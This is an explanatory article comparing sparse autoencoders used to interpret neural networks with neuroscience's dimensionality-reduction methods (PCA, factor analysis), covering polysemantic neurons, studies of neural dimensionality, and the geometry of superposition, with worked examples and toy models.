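# Sparse autoencoders and dimensionality reduction: looking for more features than neurons

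## Neurons, features and latent factors

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which turns a list of incoming numbers into one outgoing number. Neurons in the brain are cells that fire electrical pulses at changing rates. Researchers can record hundreds or thousands of neurons of either kind at once, but the raw recordings are very hard to interpret. Researchers usually assume that hidden variables drive the activity, each affecting many neurons, and try to infer those variables from the recordings.

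Neuroscientists mostly expect far fewer hidden variables than neurons, and they look for them with dimensionality reduction, which replaces a long list of activity values with a short one. Researchers who study language models and image classifiers generally expect more hidden variables than neurons. Since about 2023, they have made heavy use of the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that rewrites the same kind of list as a longer one in which nearly all the entries are zero.

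### One model for several methods

For any one input, the activity values of a layer's d units form a list of d numbers, the activation vector x. This vector can be pictured as a point in a space with d axes, one per unit. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model. Each word or word fragment the model read gave one point in a 512-dimensional space, and they used 8 billion such points. Brain recordings have the same form. In *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors*, a study of monkeys performing several movement tasks, the coordinates are the firing rates of the recorded cells in the motor cortex.

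A latent factor is a hidden variable that drives many units. Researchers who study artificial networks more often use the term "feature", meaning a property of the input that the network represents, such as "there is a cat in this picture". The two terms come from different traditions but play much the same formal role. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat the concepts in a network as latent random variables and the activation vector as the observed quantity that depends on them in some unknown way.

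The simplest dependence to assume is a weighted sum. Every factor gets its own direction in the space of activation vectors, that is, a fixed pattern across the d units. The activity is then the sum of these patterns, each multiplied by the current value of its factor. With m factors:

x ≈ f₁D₁ + f₂D₂ + … + fₘDₘ = Df

Here the dictionary D is a matrix with d rows and m columns, and f is the list of the m factor values. Most authors also add a constant vector for the average activity, which changes neither d nor m.

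The researcher observes only x and must infer both D and f from it. The equation alone does not determine them, because for any invertible m-by-m matrix R, the dictionary DR with factor values R⁻¹f gives exactly the same activity. Every method therefore needs a further constraint, and the methods differ mostly in which one they use. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) classifies several of them this way. Principal component analysis requires the dictionary's directions to be perpendicular, non-negative matrix factorization forbids negative entries, and a sparse autoencoder limits how many factor values can be nonzero.

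In principal component analysis (PCA), the first column of D is the direction along which the activity varies most, the second is the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variance, and so on. The researcher keeps only the first m columns. The motor-cortex study kept 12, enough to cover at least 60% of the variance in every task and every monkey. The researchers thought this choice "somewhat arbitrary", but their results were the same with 8 or 15.

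Factor analysis also models each unit's own noise. The model is x = μ + Df + ε, where μ is the mean activity, the factor values in f are independent normal variables with variance 1, and ε is normal noise that is independent across units. The covariance of the activity is then DDᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ is the covariance of the noise. Because Ψ is diagonal, D must account for all the covariance between units, while Ψ captures the variance specific to each unit. *Flexible neural population dynamics govern the speed and stability of sensory encoding* applies this model to spike counts from mouse visual cortex.

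A sparse autoencoder keeps the weighted sum but computes the factor values differently. Its encoder multiplies x by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant and sets any negative result to zero. Its decoder multiplies the resulting list f by D to rebuild x. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild x accurately with few nonzero entries in f. Each entry of f is an SAE latent, which may or may not correspond to a feature. Bricken and colleagues do not present the decomposition as new and call it "just a linear matrix factorization".

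Sparse autoencoders are closely related to PCA. If an autoencoder has no sparsity constraint, a linear encoder and decoder, and fewer latents than units, its best possible reconstruction is the one PCA gives. Baldi and Hornik showed this in 1989, and the primer in *Position* (2025) cites their result.

### Four different counts

Four numbers are easy to confuse in this model. The number of units, d, can be counted directly. The activity spans r dimensions, where r is the smallest number of axes needed to fix the position of every activation vector relative to the others. If all the points lie on one straight line, r is 1, however many units there are. It can never exceed d, because the points sit in a d-dimensional space. The number of factors, m, can exceed d, because a dictionary can have more columns than rows. The number of factors active at once, k, may be tiny even when m is huge. A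 dictionary with m < d is undercomplete, and one with m > d is overcomplete.

The made-up layer below has three units and four factors, and all four numbers differ. Each column of the table shows the pattern that one kind of object produces across the units.

| | cat | car | tree | boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unit 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| unit 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| unit 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose every picture contains only one kind of object, so k = 1. A tree of strength 2 gives f = (0, 0, 2, 0) and activity x = (2, 2, 4). Here f is sparse because only one factor is active, even though all three units are active. In every column, the third entry is the sum of the first two. The first two units therefore determine the third, and all the activity lies in a plane. The layer has d = 3, r = 2, m = 4 and k = 1.

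PCA on this layer would find two components that reproduce the activity without error, correctly giving r = 2. It would not show that the points lie on four separate rays within the plane, one for each kind of object, which correspond to the factors.

However, the extra factors make the activity ambiguous. If two kinds of object may appear together, x = (2, 2, 4) could come from a cat and a car of strength 2 each instead of a tree, since 2·(1, 0, 1) + 2·(0, 1, 1) = (2, 2, 4). With no limit on k, there are infinitely many solutions, because the layer supplies two independent equations for four unknowns. Identifying the tree therefore requires an assumption beyond the activity itself, such as the rule that only one factor is active at a time.

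Choosing r for real data takes judgement, because noise in individual units pushes the points off any exact plane. *Multiregion neuronal activity*, a review of brain recordings, reports that across many brain areas and tasks, far fewer dimensions than neurons explain most of the variance in the firing of hundreds of cells. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for artificial networks, whose activity typically spans all the available dimensions, so methods that reduce the number of dimensions miss much of the structure. Some of this difference may be between brains and artificial networks themselves, but some of it comes from how dimensions are counted. Explaining most of the variance is a weaker requirement than explaining all of it, and 12 components that explain 60% leave up to 40% in other dimensions.

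The number m is even harder to determine, because in practice the researcher chooses it. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 columns on the same layer of 512 neurons, so the larger figure does not measure how many features the layer has. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about the ratio of factors to units, which counts candidate directions but does not by itself show whether anyone can recover the factor values.

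### Polysemantic neurons and mixed selectivity

If each factor had its own unit, we could simply label every neuron and would not need a dictionary. But unit 1 in the made-up layer responds to cats, trees and boats, and real networks also have units that respond to unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether it was detecting some subtle quality that cats and cars share, they optimized images to excite it. The images showed cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a common theme.

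A unit that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. Such units are not rare. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a count by Geva and colleagues in a small language model, where the neurons they examined fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. Polysemantic units make a network harder to interpret because an observer can't tell from a high value which of the patterns is present. The connections also become ambiguous, which is arguably worse for anyone who wants to trace a computation. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that can't be considered separately.

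Neuroscientists call a similar phenomenon mixed selectivity, in which one cell responds to a combination of several variables. The term originally described cells in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, during a complex task. In a monkey that had to remember two objects in order, one such cell fired when a particular object came first, and fired more strongly if the later test was recognition rather than recall. An experimenter who averaged over both kinds of test would conclude that the cell signals just the object. But the object and the task both affect its firing rate, so an experimenter can't separate them from the rate alone.

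The task changes how strongly this cell responds to the object, so the mixing is non-linear, meaning that no sum of an object term and a task term reproduces the response. In the model x ≈ Df, such a response needs its own factor, something like "this object, during recognition", so non-linear mixing raises m and may also raise r. How common non-linear mixing is in the brain remains unclear. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, a review, treats it as the normal case and linear mixing as marginal, but the recordings in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* showed only limited non-linear selectivity in both areas named in the title.

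In a survey of what neuroscience could offer to people who interpret artificial networks, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note that theorists of the brain see mixed selectivity as a source of flexible, high-dimensional codes, while interpretability researchers see it mainly as an obstacle. The same linear model can still describe both brains and artificial networks, as Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) show in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. In their model, each unit mixes a shared set of features, there are typically at least as many features as units, and only a few features are active for any one stimulus.

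A layer can have polysemantic units without having more features than units (m > d). Shi and colleagues give an example with two features and two units, in which each feature starts with its own unit. Rotating both feature directions by 45° gives the first feature the pattern (0.71, 0.71) and the second (−0.71, 0.71). Both units now respond to both features, yet m = d = 2, the directions are still perpendicular, and rotating back restores the original code exactly.

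Bricken and colleagues found a second way that neurons can become polysemantic. A single on/off neuron might help a model predict the next word in four equally common situations, A to D, each with its own correct answer. If the neuron fires only in A, the model is certain there and guesses among three answers the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two answers, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, is one of several possible causes of polysemanticity.

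### Whether factors must be fewer than neurons

He and colleagues write that sparse autoencoders are "in some ways the opposite of a dimensionality reduction technique", because they aim to find more concepts than the population has dimensions. Both approaches try to identify the latent factors that drive the activity. Neuroscientists assume that these factors are fewer than the neurons that represent them, "but that assumption can be relaxed".

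The survey, a long paper about levels of explanation, gives this remark only part of a paragraph and offers no proof or experiment to support it. The sentence cites only work by Zimnik and colleagues on a method called sparse component analysis, which supports the description of what neuroscientists assume but not the claim that they could do without that assumption.

The claim is algebraically sound, since the three-unit layer above has four factors. But (2, 2, 4) could be interpreted in only one way there because we knew the dictionary and only one factor was active at a time. With real neurons, nobody knows the dictionary, the number of factors or the value of k beforehand.

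## Why neuroscience looks for fewer factors than neurons

Neuroscientists usually deal with this uncertainty by assuming that a few factors drive all the recorded neurons. Their two standard methods reflect this assumption. Principal component analysis cannot return more components than there are neurons, and researchers nearly always fit factor analysis with far fewer factors than neurons.

### Principal component analysis step by step

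The data form a table with one column per neuron and one row per time step or trial. The researcher subtracts each neuron's average, leaving only the fluctuations, and then computes the d × d covariance matrix C. Each diagonal entry is one neuron's variance, and every other entry measures how strongly two neurons rise and fall together.

The next step is to find the eigenvectors of C, which are the directions v that satisfy Cv = λv, where λ is the variance of the activity along v. Suppose two neurons each have a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4. The activity then has variance 9 along the direction (1, 1), where both neurons rise together, and variance 1 along (1, −1), where one rises as the other falls. The total variance is still 10, but 90% of it is now along (1, 1).

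Finally, the researcher keeps the m directions with the largest variances and replaces each activation vector with its m coordinates along them. Multiplying each coordinate by its direction, summing the results and adding the averages back approximates the original activity. No other flat m-dimensional description has a smaller squared error.

This procedure doesn't determine m, so researchers often add components until they explain some threshold share of the variance, such as 80% or 90%. The procedure also treats all variance alike, so one neuron that fires erratically can take up a whole component, even if its fluctuations are unrelated to any other neuron's.

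### Factor analysis and private noise

Factor analysis copes better with erratic neurons because it models each neuron's own noise separately. Neuroscientists often write the model from the previous section as

x = μ + Lz + ε

Here the loading matrix L is the dictionary D, and z is f, the list of factor values. A neuron's loading on a factor is how much its activity changes when the factor rises by one. In this notation, the covariance of the activity is LLᵀ + Ψ, where the diagonal matrix Ψ again holds each neuron's private noise.

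Take three neurons with this covariance matrix:

| | neuron 1 | neuron 2 | neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| neuron 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| neuron 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| neuron 3 | 2 | 2 | 20 |

A model with one factor needs three loadings whose products match the covariances. The first two must multiply to 4, and the third must give 2 when multiplied by either of them. Only 2, 2 and 1 work, or all three with minus signs. The factor therefore explains 4 of the variance of neuron 1, 4 of neuron 2 and 1 of neuron 3. The remaining 1, 1 and 19 go into Ψ as private noise. PCA on the same matrix gives a first component of about (0.17, 0.17, 0.97), which explains 69% of the total variance but is almost entirely neuron 3.

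With more neurons there is usually no exact solution, so software searches for the L and Ψ that make the data most probable. Triplett and Goodhill (2019), in *Probabilistic Encoding Models for Multivariate Neural Data*, point out that a small m helps by reducing the number of values to estimate. An unrestricted covariance matrix has (d² + d)/2 separate entries, while L and Ψ together have (m + 1)d. For 100 neurons and 10 factors, that is 1,100 values instead of 5,050.

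To choose m, researchers commonly use cross-validation. They fit the model to some of the trials, measure how probable it makes the trials they left out, and repeat this for different values of m. For one left-out activation vector, the log-likelihood is

ln p(x) = −½ [d ln 2π + ln det C + (x − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(x − μ)]

where C = LLᵀ + Ψ. The last term is large when x lies far from the average in a direction where the model predicts little variation. The term ln det C keeps the model from escaping this penalty by predicting large variation in every direction.

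Adding a factor never lowers the best achievable likelihood on the trials used to fit the model. On held-out trials, the likelihood rises while new factors capture recurring patterns and falls once they capture noise specific to the fitted trials, so researchers choose the number of factors, m, at which it peaks. But the peak depends on the amount of data. Williamson, Cowley and colleagues (2016), in *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models*, applied factor analysis to recordings from macaque primary visual cortex and found more shared dimensions when they included more neurons and trials. A peak at 10 factors therefore means that the data can support 10, though the brain area may well have more.

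### The rotation problem

Even with the right m, factor analysis does not determine what the factors are. In the previous section, a matrix R changed the dictionary and its inverse changed the factor values to compensate. This ambiguity remains whenever R is a rotation. The loadings L become LR and the factors z become Rᵀz. The covariance stays the same because RRᵀ is the identity, so LRRᵀLᵀ = LLᵀ. The new factors are still independent normal variables with variance 1, as the model assumes, so no amount of data can distinguish the two versions.

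For example, suppose that factor A drives neurons 1 to 3 and factor B drives neurons 4 to 6. Rotating both by 45° gives the loadings on the right:

| | factor A | factor B | rotated factor 1 | rotated factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neurons 1–3 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| neurons 4–6 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The original interpretation has two groups of neurons, each with its own input. The rotated interpretation has a global signal that excites all six neurons and a second signal that moves activity from one group to the other. These seem to describe different circuits, but both predict a shared covariance of 1 within each group and 0 between the groups.

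PCA chooses its axes by convention, requiring them to be perpendicular and ranking them by variance. There is no reason to think a brain arranges its variables this way. Williams and Linderman (2021), in *Statistical Neuroscience in the Single Trial Limit*, conclude that PCA identifies only the subspace with the most variance, and that its axes generally can't be matched to real-world quantities.

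A study of the salamander retina illustrates the difference between non-negative matrix factorization and PCA. Liu and colleagues collected the images that came just before each spike of a ganglion cell. Ganglion cells receive signals from bipolar cells, and separate experiments had measured which part of the visual field each bipolar cell responds to. Non-negative matrix factorization produced factors that closely matched individual bipolar cells, whereas PCA mixed several cells into each component. Under certain conditions, forbidding negative entries leaves only one possible solution, apart from the order and scale of the factors.

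Experimenters can also choose the axes using what they know about the task. In *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016) analysed 832 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that were comparing two vibrations. Ordinary principal components can mix the stimulus, the decision and the time within the trial. Their modified PCA uses labels for these variables to find axes that each follow one of them, and it explained almost as much variance as ordinary PCA. It only works for variables that the experimenter has already thought of.

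Factor analysis can't identify the directions of individual factors because it assumes the factors are normally distributed. Independent normal variables with equal variance form a round cloud of points, which looks the same after any rotation. Factors that are zero most of the time would form a cloud with arms along their own directions, which could make those directions detectable in the data.

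### Reasons for expecting few factors

*Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (Humphries, 2020) distinguishes two views of dimensionality reduction. The weak principle is that reducing the dimensions is a convenient way to make sense of complicated recordings. The strong principle is that the brain computes with a few latent signals, which its many neurons carry noisily and redundantly. The usual reasons for assuming few factors support one or the other, but people don't always distinguish the two principles.

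Humphries counts the fact that neurons vary together as evidence for the strong principle, especially where the correlations last. In the motor system of the sea slug *Aplysia* they persist for an hour or more, and in cells that track an animal's heading they persist from waking into sleep. Humphries also argues that any correlation at all means the activity has fewer dimensions than neurons. In the strict linear sense this is too strong. The two neurons with a covariance of 4 are highly correlated, but describing their activity exactly still takes two numbers. Correlation can make some dimensions matter less without removing them. It is also a poor guide to the number of factors, since the three-unit layer in the previous section had completely redundant units and four factors.

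Averaging out noise is mainly a matter of convenience. Individual neurons are unreliable, and if 100 of them carry the same factor with equal, independent noise, their average has a tenth of the noise of a single neuron. That can make a signal visible on a single trial. But factor analysis treats any activity unique to one recorded neuron as noise. Humphries mentions "soloist" neurons, whose activity is unrelated to that of most other neurons. Modelling work suggests that in visual cortex these may be the cells that respond most consistently to a stimulus. If so, dimensionality reduction would discard some of the best information in the recording.

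A shortage of data is another practical reason to look for fewer factors. Williams and Linderman discuss a recording by Rumyantsev and colleagues of about 1,000 neurons over about 600 trials. The neurons form 499,500 pairs, so there were far more correlations to estimate than trials. The estimates can still be accurate if the variance is concentrated in a few directions. The number of trials required depends mostly on the effective dimensionality, which is the total variance divided by the variance of the largest component. For the pair of neurons above, it is 10/9, or about 1.1. The recording gave some support for assuming that the variance was concentrated, because it fell off quickly from one component to the next. However, 600 trials could not reveal more than 599 dimensions, even if the brain used more.

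Researchers also argue that their tasks are simple. A monkey that repeatedly reaches for the same few targets may use only a small part of what its motor cortex can do. This is a claim about the experiment, and Humphries warns that simple tasks can make a high-dimensional system look low-dimensional.

Finally, people can look at a plot of two or three factors but not a thousand. This is a good reason to use dimensionality reduction, but it isn't evidence about the brain.

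The better evidence for the strong principle comes from experiments that don't depend on counting components. Humphries describes one by Sadtler and colleagues in which monkeys moved a cursor using the activity of about 90 units in their motor cortex. That activity took about 10 dimensions to describe. The experimenters then changed how the activity moved the cursor. The monkeys relearned the task faster and more accurately when the new rule relied on the existing dimensions than when it required activity outside them. This suggests that the dimensions reflect a real constraint on the circuit, at least for this kind of learning.

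On the other side, Humphries points to the variety of cells in the cortex. One survey found 117 types of neuron in the mouse cortex. Simulated networks with hardly any cell types can reproduce the low-dimensional activity, so it is unclear why the brain would need so many. Single neurons can also perform complex computations in their branches, which would be unnecessary if the population only had to produce a few simple signals. Humphries suggests that both principles hold in the brain.

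### The dimensionality of large recordings

Until recently, most recordings were too small to show high-dimensional activity even if it existed. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), Stringer and colleagues imaged about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice while showing them 2,800 natural images, each twice. They counted only the variance common to both responses, which excludes noise that differs between showings.

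The researchers found no point at which the components stopped mattering. The variance of the nth component was roughly proportional to 1/n, so the tenth component had about a tenth of the variance of the first. Natural images also follow a power law, but the pattern in the neurons remained when the researchers removed that power law from the images. They also proved that if the variance fell off more slowly, the neural code could not be smooth, and tiny changes to an image could dominate the response.

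It is hard to say whether a 1/n pattern counts as high-dimensional, because different measures give very different answers for the same data. If the pattern held exactly over 2,800 components, the first 10 would contain 34% of the variance and the first 100 would contain 61%, but reaching 90% would take about 1,200. Another common measure, the participation ratio, squares the sum of the component variances and divides by the sum of their squares. It equals k when k components have equal variance and the rest have none. For the same 1/n pattern, it is about 44. A commentary in The Transmitter argues that activity can be both high-dimensional and low-dimensional because researchers use different definitions.

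The pattern is also somewhat uncertain. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex*, by Pospisil and Pillow, re-estimates it and finds that the later components shrink faster than a single power law predicts, leaving more of the signal in the early ones. But *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2025) reports a power law in humans that extends over nearly four orders of magnitude in the number of dimensions.

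Humphries uses another of Stringer and colleagues' recordings, of spontaneous activity, to show how easily the same result can be read as high- or low-dimensional. In that recording, 128 components accounted for about 86% of the variance of some 10,000 neurons. Stringer and colleagues considered this high-dimensional, but 128 is only about 1% of the possible maximum. The figure of 128 may be an underestimate, because the microscope took only two frames per second. Neurons that fire at slightly different moments within half a second look synchronized, and longer time steps generally give fewer dimensions. It may also be an overestimate, because linear methods need extra dimensions to cover a curved manifold.

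In *Simultaneous, cortex-wide dynamics of up to 1 million neurons reveal unbounded scaling*, Manley, Lu and colleagues (2024) imaged far more cells, up to a million neurons across the mouse cortex. They split the neurons into two groups and looked for patterns of activity that the groups reliably shared, so that noise in individual cells could not create a dimension. The number of reliable dimensions kept growing as they included more neurons, with no sign of a limit. Half of the variance lay in 16 dimensions, which were related to the animals' behaviour. Most of the others had no immediate connection to what the mice were doing or sensing.

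This is strong evidence that a few components don't capture all the reliable activity, but weaker evidence about how many variables the cortex uses. Larger samples make faint shared patterns easier to detect, so some of the growth may come from better measurement. Nobody knows what the extra dimensions represent, so they could be thousands of separate variables or a smaller number combined in complicated ways.

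Other measures do level off. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* (2026) extrapolates from electrode recordings and finds that the participation ratio grows more slowly than the number of neurons. This assumes that the typical correlations stay the same in larger populations. The arithmetic is simple when all neurons have the same variance. If the average squared correlation between pairs is ρ², the participation ratio is

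d / (1 + (d − 1)ρ²)

With ρ² = 0.01, the participation ratio is about 9 for 10 neurons, 91 for 1,000 neurons and almost exactly 100 for a million. For small groups, it grows nearly in proportion to the number of neurons. This fits *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity* (Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera, 2016), which found linear growth in small groups of neurons in the sensory cortex of rats. The participation ratio can level off without contradicting Manley and colleagues, because it gives little weight to dimensions with little variance, while their method counts every dimension it can detect reliably.

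The most direct challenge to the argument from simple tasks comes from a study of the motor cortex. In *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills*, Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues (2025) trained two macaques to push on a handle that didn't move. The force controlled the height of a Pac-Man icon, which had to follow a scrolling path of dots. The monkeys only pushed forward, but the paths required steady forces, slow ramps and rapid oscillations. The researchers recorded 1,257 neurons in one monkey and 864 in the other.

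Reaching 90% of the variance in neural activity took more than 75 components in each monkey, whereas a few should have been enough if the physical simplicity of the task limited the activity. Four components were enough for muscle activity. Estimates for neural activity in reaching tasks, which involve movement in several directions, are typically about 10 to 12 components.

The researchers attribute the extra dimensions to different ways of controlling the force. A monkey can correct errors as they appear when the force changes slowly, but it has to anticipate the pattern when the force oscillates quickly. Activity during the steady forces and the fast oscillations shared few dimensions. When the researchers turned the display upside down, the monkeys eventually learned to produce the same forces, but with different neural activity. The earlier study may therefore have found similar dimensions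 across several movement tasks because those tasks drew on the same skills.

The results also show that a variance threshold can miss a signal that matters to the animal but makes up little of the activity. A single direction in the activity predicted the force almost perfectly, with R² values of 0.99 and 0.96, but it accounted for at most 13% of the variance in one monkey and 7% in the other.

High dimensionality weakens the case for a handful of factors, but none of these studies tests whether the brain has more factors than neurons (m > d). The number of dimensions in a recording can't exceed d. The 75 components in motor cortex are less than a tenth of the number of neurons, but even if the activity had used every possible dimension, d factors or 10d factors could have given the same count. Factor analysis doesn't help either, because researchers set m below d before they fit it, and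 a covariance matrix can reveal only a limited number of factors.

### Neurons outside the recording

A further complication is that, in the brain, d is the number of neurons recorded, not the number in the area. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) report that electrodes can now record several thousand neurons at once, and imaging can reach about a million in the mouse cortex and nearly the whole brain of a larval zebrafish. Most studies still record a small, uneven sample of the area they describe.

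"Fewer factors than neurons" can mean fewer than the neurons recorded or fewer than the neurons in the whole area. The first is a much stronger assumption. For example, if an area has a million neurons and 10,000 factors, it has a hundred neurons for every factor, but researchers who record 500 of those neurons have more factors than neurons in their data (m > d).

Small samples are particularly likely to miss factors that affect few neurons. Suppose a factor in this imaginary area drives 1,000 of the million neurons. A random sample of 500 would include, on average, 0.5 neurons that respond to it. Only about 9% of such samples would include two or more, the minimum for the factor to create shared variation. The rest would include either no neuron that responds to the factor or just one, in which case its effect would look like that neuron's private noise.

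How much the sample matters depends on how the circuit is wired. *Population activity structure of excitatory and inhibitory neurons* (Bittner, Williamson and colleagues, 2017) showed this in simulated networks of 5,000 neurons. In one network, the 4,000 excitatory neurons formed 50 tightly connected clusters. Factor analysis of 750 excitatory neurons found that about 24 dimensions explained 95% of the shared variance, and this number had stopped rising as the sample grew. For 750 inhibitory neurons from the same network, the number was about 247 and still rising.

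Statistical corrections can help with part of this. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) develops an estimator for the participation ratio that activity would have with unlimited neurons and stimuli. But a correction has to assume that the unrecorded neurons resemble the recorded ones, and it estimates the number of dimensions without identifying any missing factor.

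Artificial networks don't have this problem. Lindsay (2022) points out in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that researchers can observe every unit and connection at once, under any conditions, and can change any unit or connection to see what happens. They can't yet do this for even the simplest animals. In a layer of 512 units, d is exactly 512, and if the layer has more features than that, missing neurons cannot be the explanation.

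## How a layer can hold more features than it has neurons

A layer of 512 units can have at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, the layer represents more than 512 features, so some of their directions must overlap. An active feature then also changes the readings of the features it overlaps with, which is called interference.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

Give every feature direction a length of 1. The overlap between two directions is then their dot product, which is 0 if they are perpendicular, 1 if they are identical and −1 if they are opposite. The simplest way to read feature i is to take the dot product of its direction with the activation vector:

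Dᵢ·x = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ(Dᵢ·Dⱼ), summing over all j ≠ i

The first term is the value of the feature, and the sum is the interference from all the others.

With m features in d dimensions, and m > d, the largest overlap (ignoring its sign) is at least

√((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

For a layer with d = 512 neurons and m = 4,096 features, the Welch bound is √(3,584 / (512 × 4,095)), or about 0.041. The bound therefore does not rule out eight features per neuron with every overlap around 4%.

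The proof starts with an m × m table of all the dot products. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to m. Because the directions lie in d dimensions, at most d eigenvalues are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least m²/d. That sum equals the sum of all the squared entries in the table. Subtracting m for the diagonal leaves at least m²/d − m for the m(m − 1) off-diagonal entries, which are the overlaps. The average squared overlap is therefore at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)), and the largest overlap is at least the square root of this average.

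The bound hardly grows as features are added. For 512 dimensions it never exceeds 1/√512, or about 0.044. Only special arrangements in which every pair of directions overlaps equally reach it exactly. Random directions have a similar typical overlap, but some pairs overlap much more. Among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the worst of the 8.4 million pairs should overlap by about 0.23.

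If we tolerate overlaps of that size, the number of available directions grows exponentially with d. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses the fact that two random directions overlap by more than μ with probability at most 2exp(−dμ²/2). For μ = 0.3, this guarantees room for at least 100,000 directions in 512 dimensions and 10 billion in 1,024.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, measured the average squared interference under the best linear readout and found that dictionaries of random directions came within 0.05% of the theoretical minimum. A trained network's closeness to that minimum is therefore weak evidence of what it has learned.

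Small overlaps can still add up when many features are active. If k features in d dimensions are active at strength 1 and their overlaps have random signs, the interference is typically about √(k/d), which is 0.2 for 20 active features in 512 dimensions. If 20 overlaps of 0.041 all have the same sign, they add up to about 0.8, almost as much as the signal from a feature that is active at strength 1.

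### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has one unit and two features with opposite directions, so x = f₁ − f₂. Suppose each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying it to x gives an estimate of f₁, and applying it to −x gives an estimate of f₂.

| f₁ | f₂ | x | reading of f₁ | reading of f₂ |
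|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ReLU readout is wrong only in the last row, which occurs with probability p². Each feature has variance p(1 − p), so the readout explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of that variance, or 89% for p = 0.1 and 99% for p = 0.01.

A linear readout can only multiply x by a constant and add another constant. If each feature has variance v, then x has variance 2v and its covariance with f₁ is v. The best linear readout therefore explains v²/(v × 2v), or half the variance, however rare the features are. A correct readout of f₁ would output 0 for both x = −1 and x = 0 but 1 for x = 1, and no straight line does this. A researcher who used a linear test on this layer could conclude that the layer represents both features badly.

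The alternative is to store one feature exactly and drop the other. Shi and colleagues compare the total squared errors. Sharing has an error of 2p², while dropping a feature and always reading it as 0 has an error of p, so sharing is better when p is below ½. They note that reading the dropped feature as its average would be a stronger alternative. Its error is p(1 − p), so sharing would then be better only when p is below ⅓.

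Three features fit in a plane in much the same way, with directions 120° apart and overlaps of −½. When one feature is active, the other two readings are negative and the ReLU sets them to zero. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel and x is zero, just as it is when none is active. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with red, green and blue as the three features. A dark red and a salmon pink have the same activation vector, so no readout can distinguish them. If at most two of the three colours can be present, each vector has only one interpretation.

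### Toy models of superposition

These examples show that superposition is possible, but not that training produces it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it does, using small networks and made-up features. Each of the m feature values was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed the feature values f into d dimensions, x = Df, and then estimated them as ReLU(Dᵀx + b). Training adjusted D and the constants b to reduce the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. Because the researchers had made up the features, they could read the learned directions from D.

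Without the ReLU, the network stored the d most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest, much as PCA would. With the ReLU, the result depended on how often the features were zero. In one experiment with five features and two dimensions:

- When the features were never zero, the network stored the two most important ones and dropped the other three.
- When they were zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions.
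- When they were zero 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

For the linear network, the error is roughly

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Dᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Dᵢ·Dⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, and the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. Storing a feature reduces the first sum, but any overlap adds to the second, and in a linear network the gain is never worth the cost. The ReLU makes negative overlaps free whenever only one feature is active. A slightly negative b also removes small positive interference, at the price of shrinking the real signal. As features become rarer, inputs with several active features matter less, so overlap becomes cheaper.

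A feature's importance also affects whether and how it is stored. With two features and one dimension, the researchers varied how rare the features were and how important the second was relative to the first. The model either dropped the second feature, stored it alone or stored it opposite the first, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. In a simplified version that can be solved exactly, the best solution also changes abruptly.

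With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the directions often formed regular shapes in separate, mutually perpendicular subspaces. The researchers measured how much of a dimension each feature had to itself, and the values clustered at a few fractions:

| arrangement | features | dimensions | dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
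| opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
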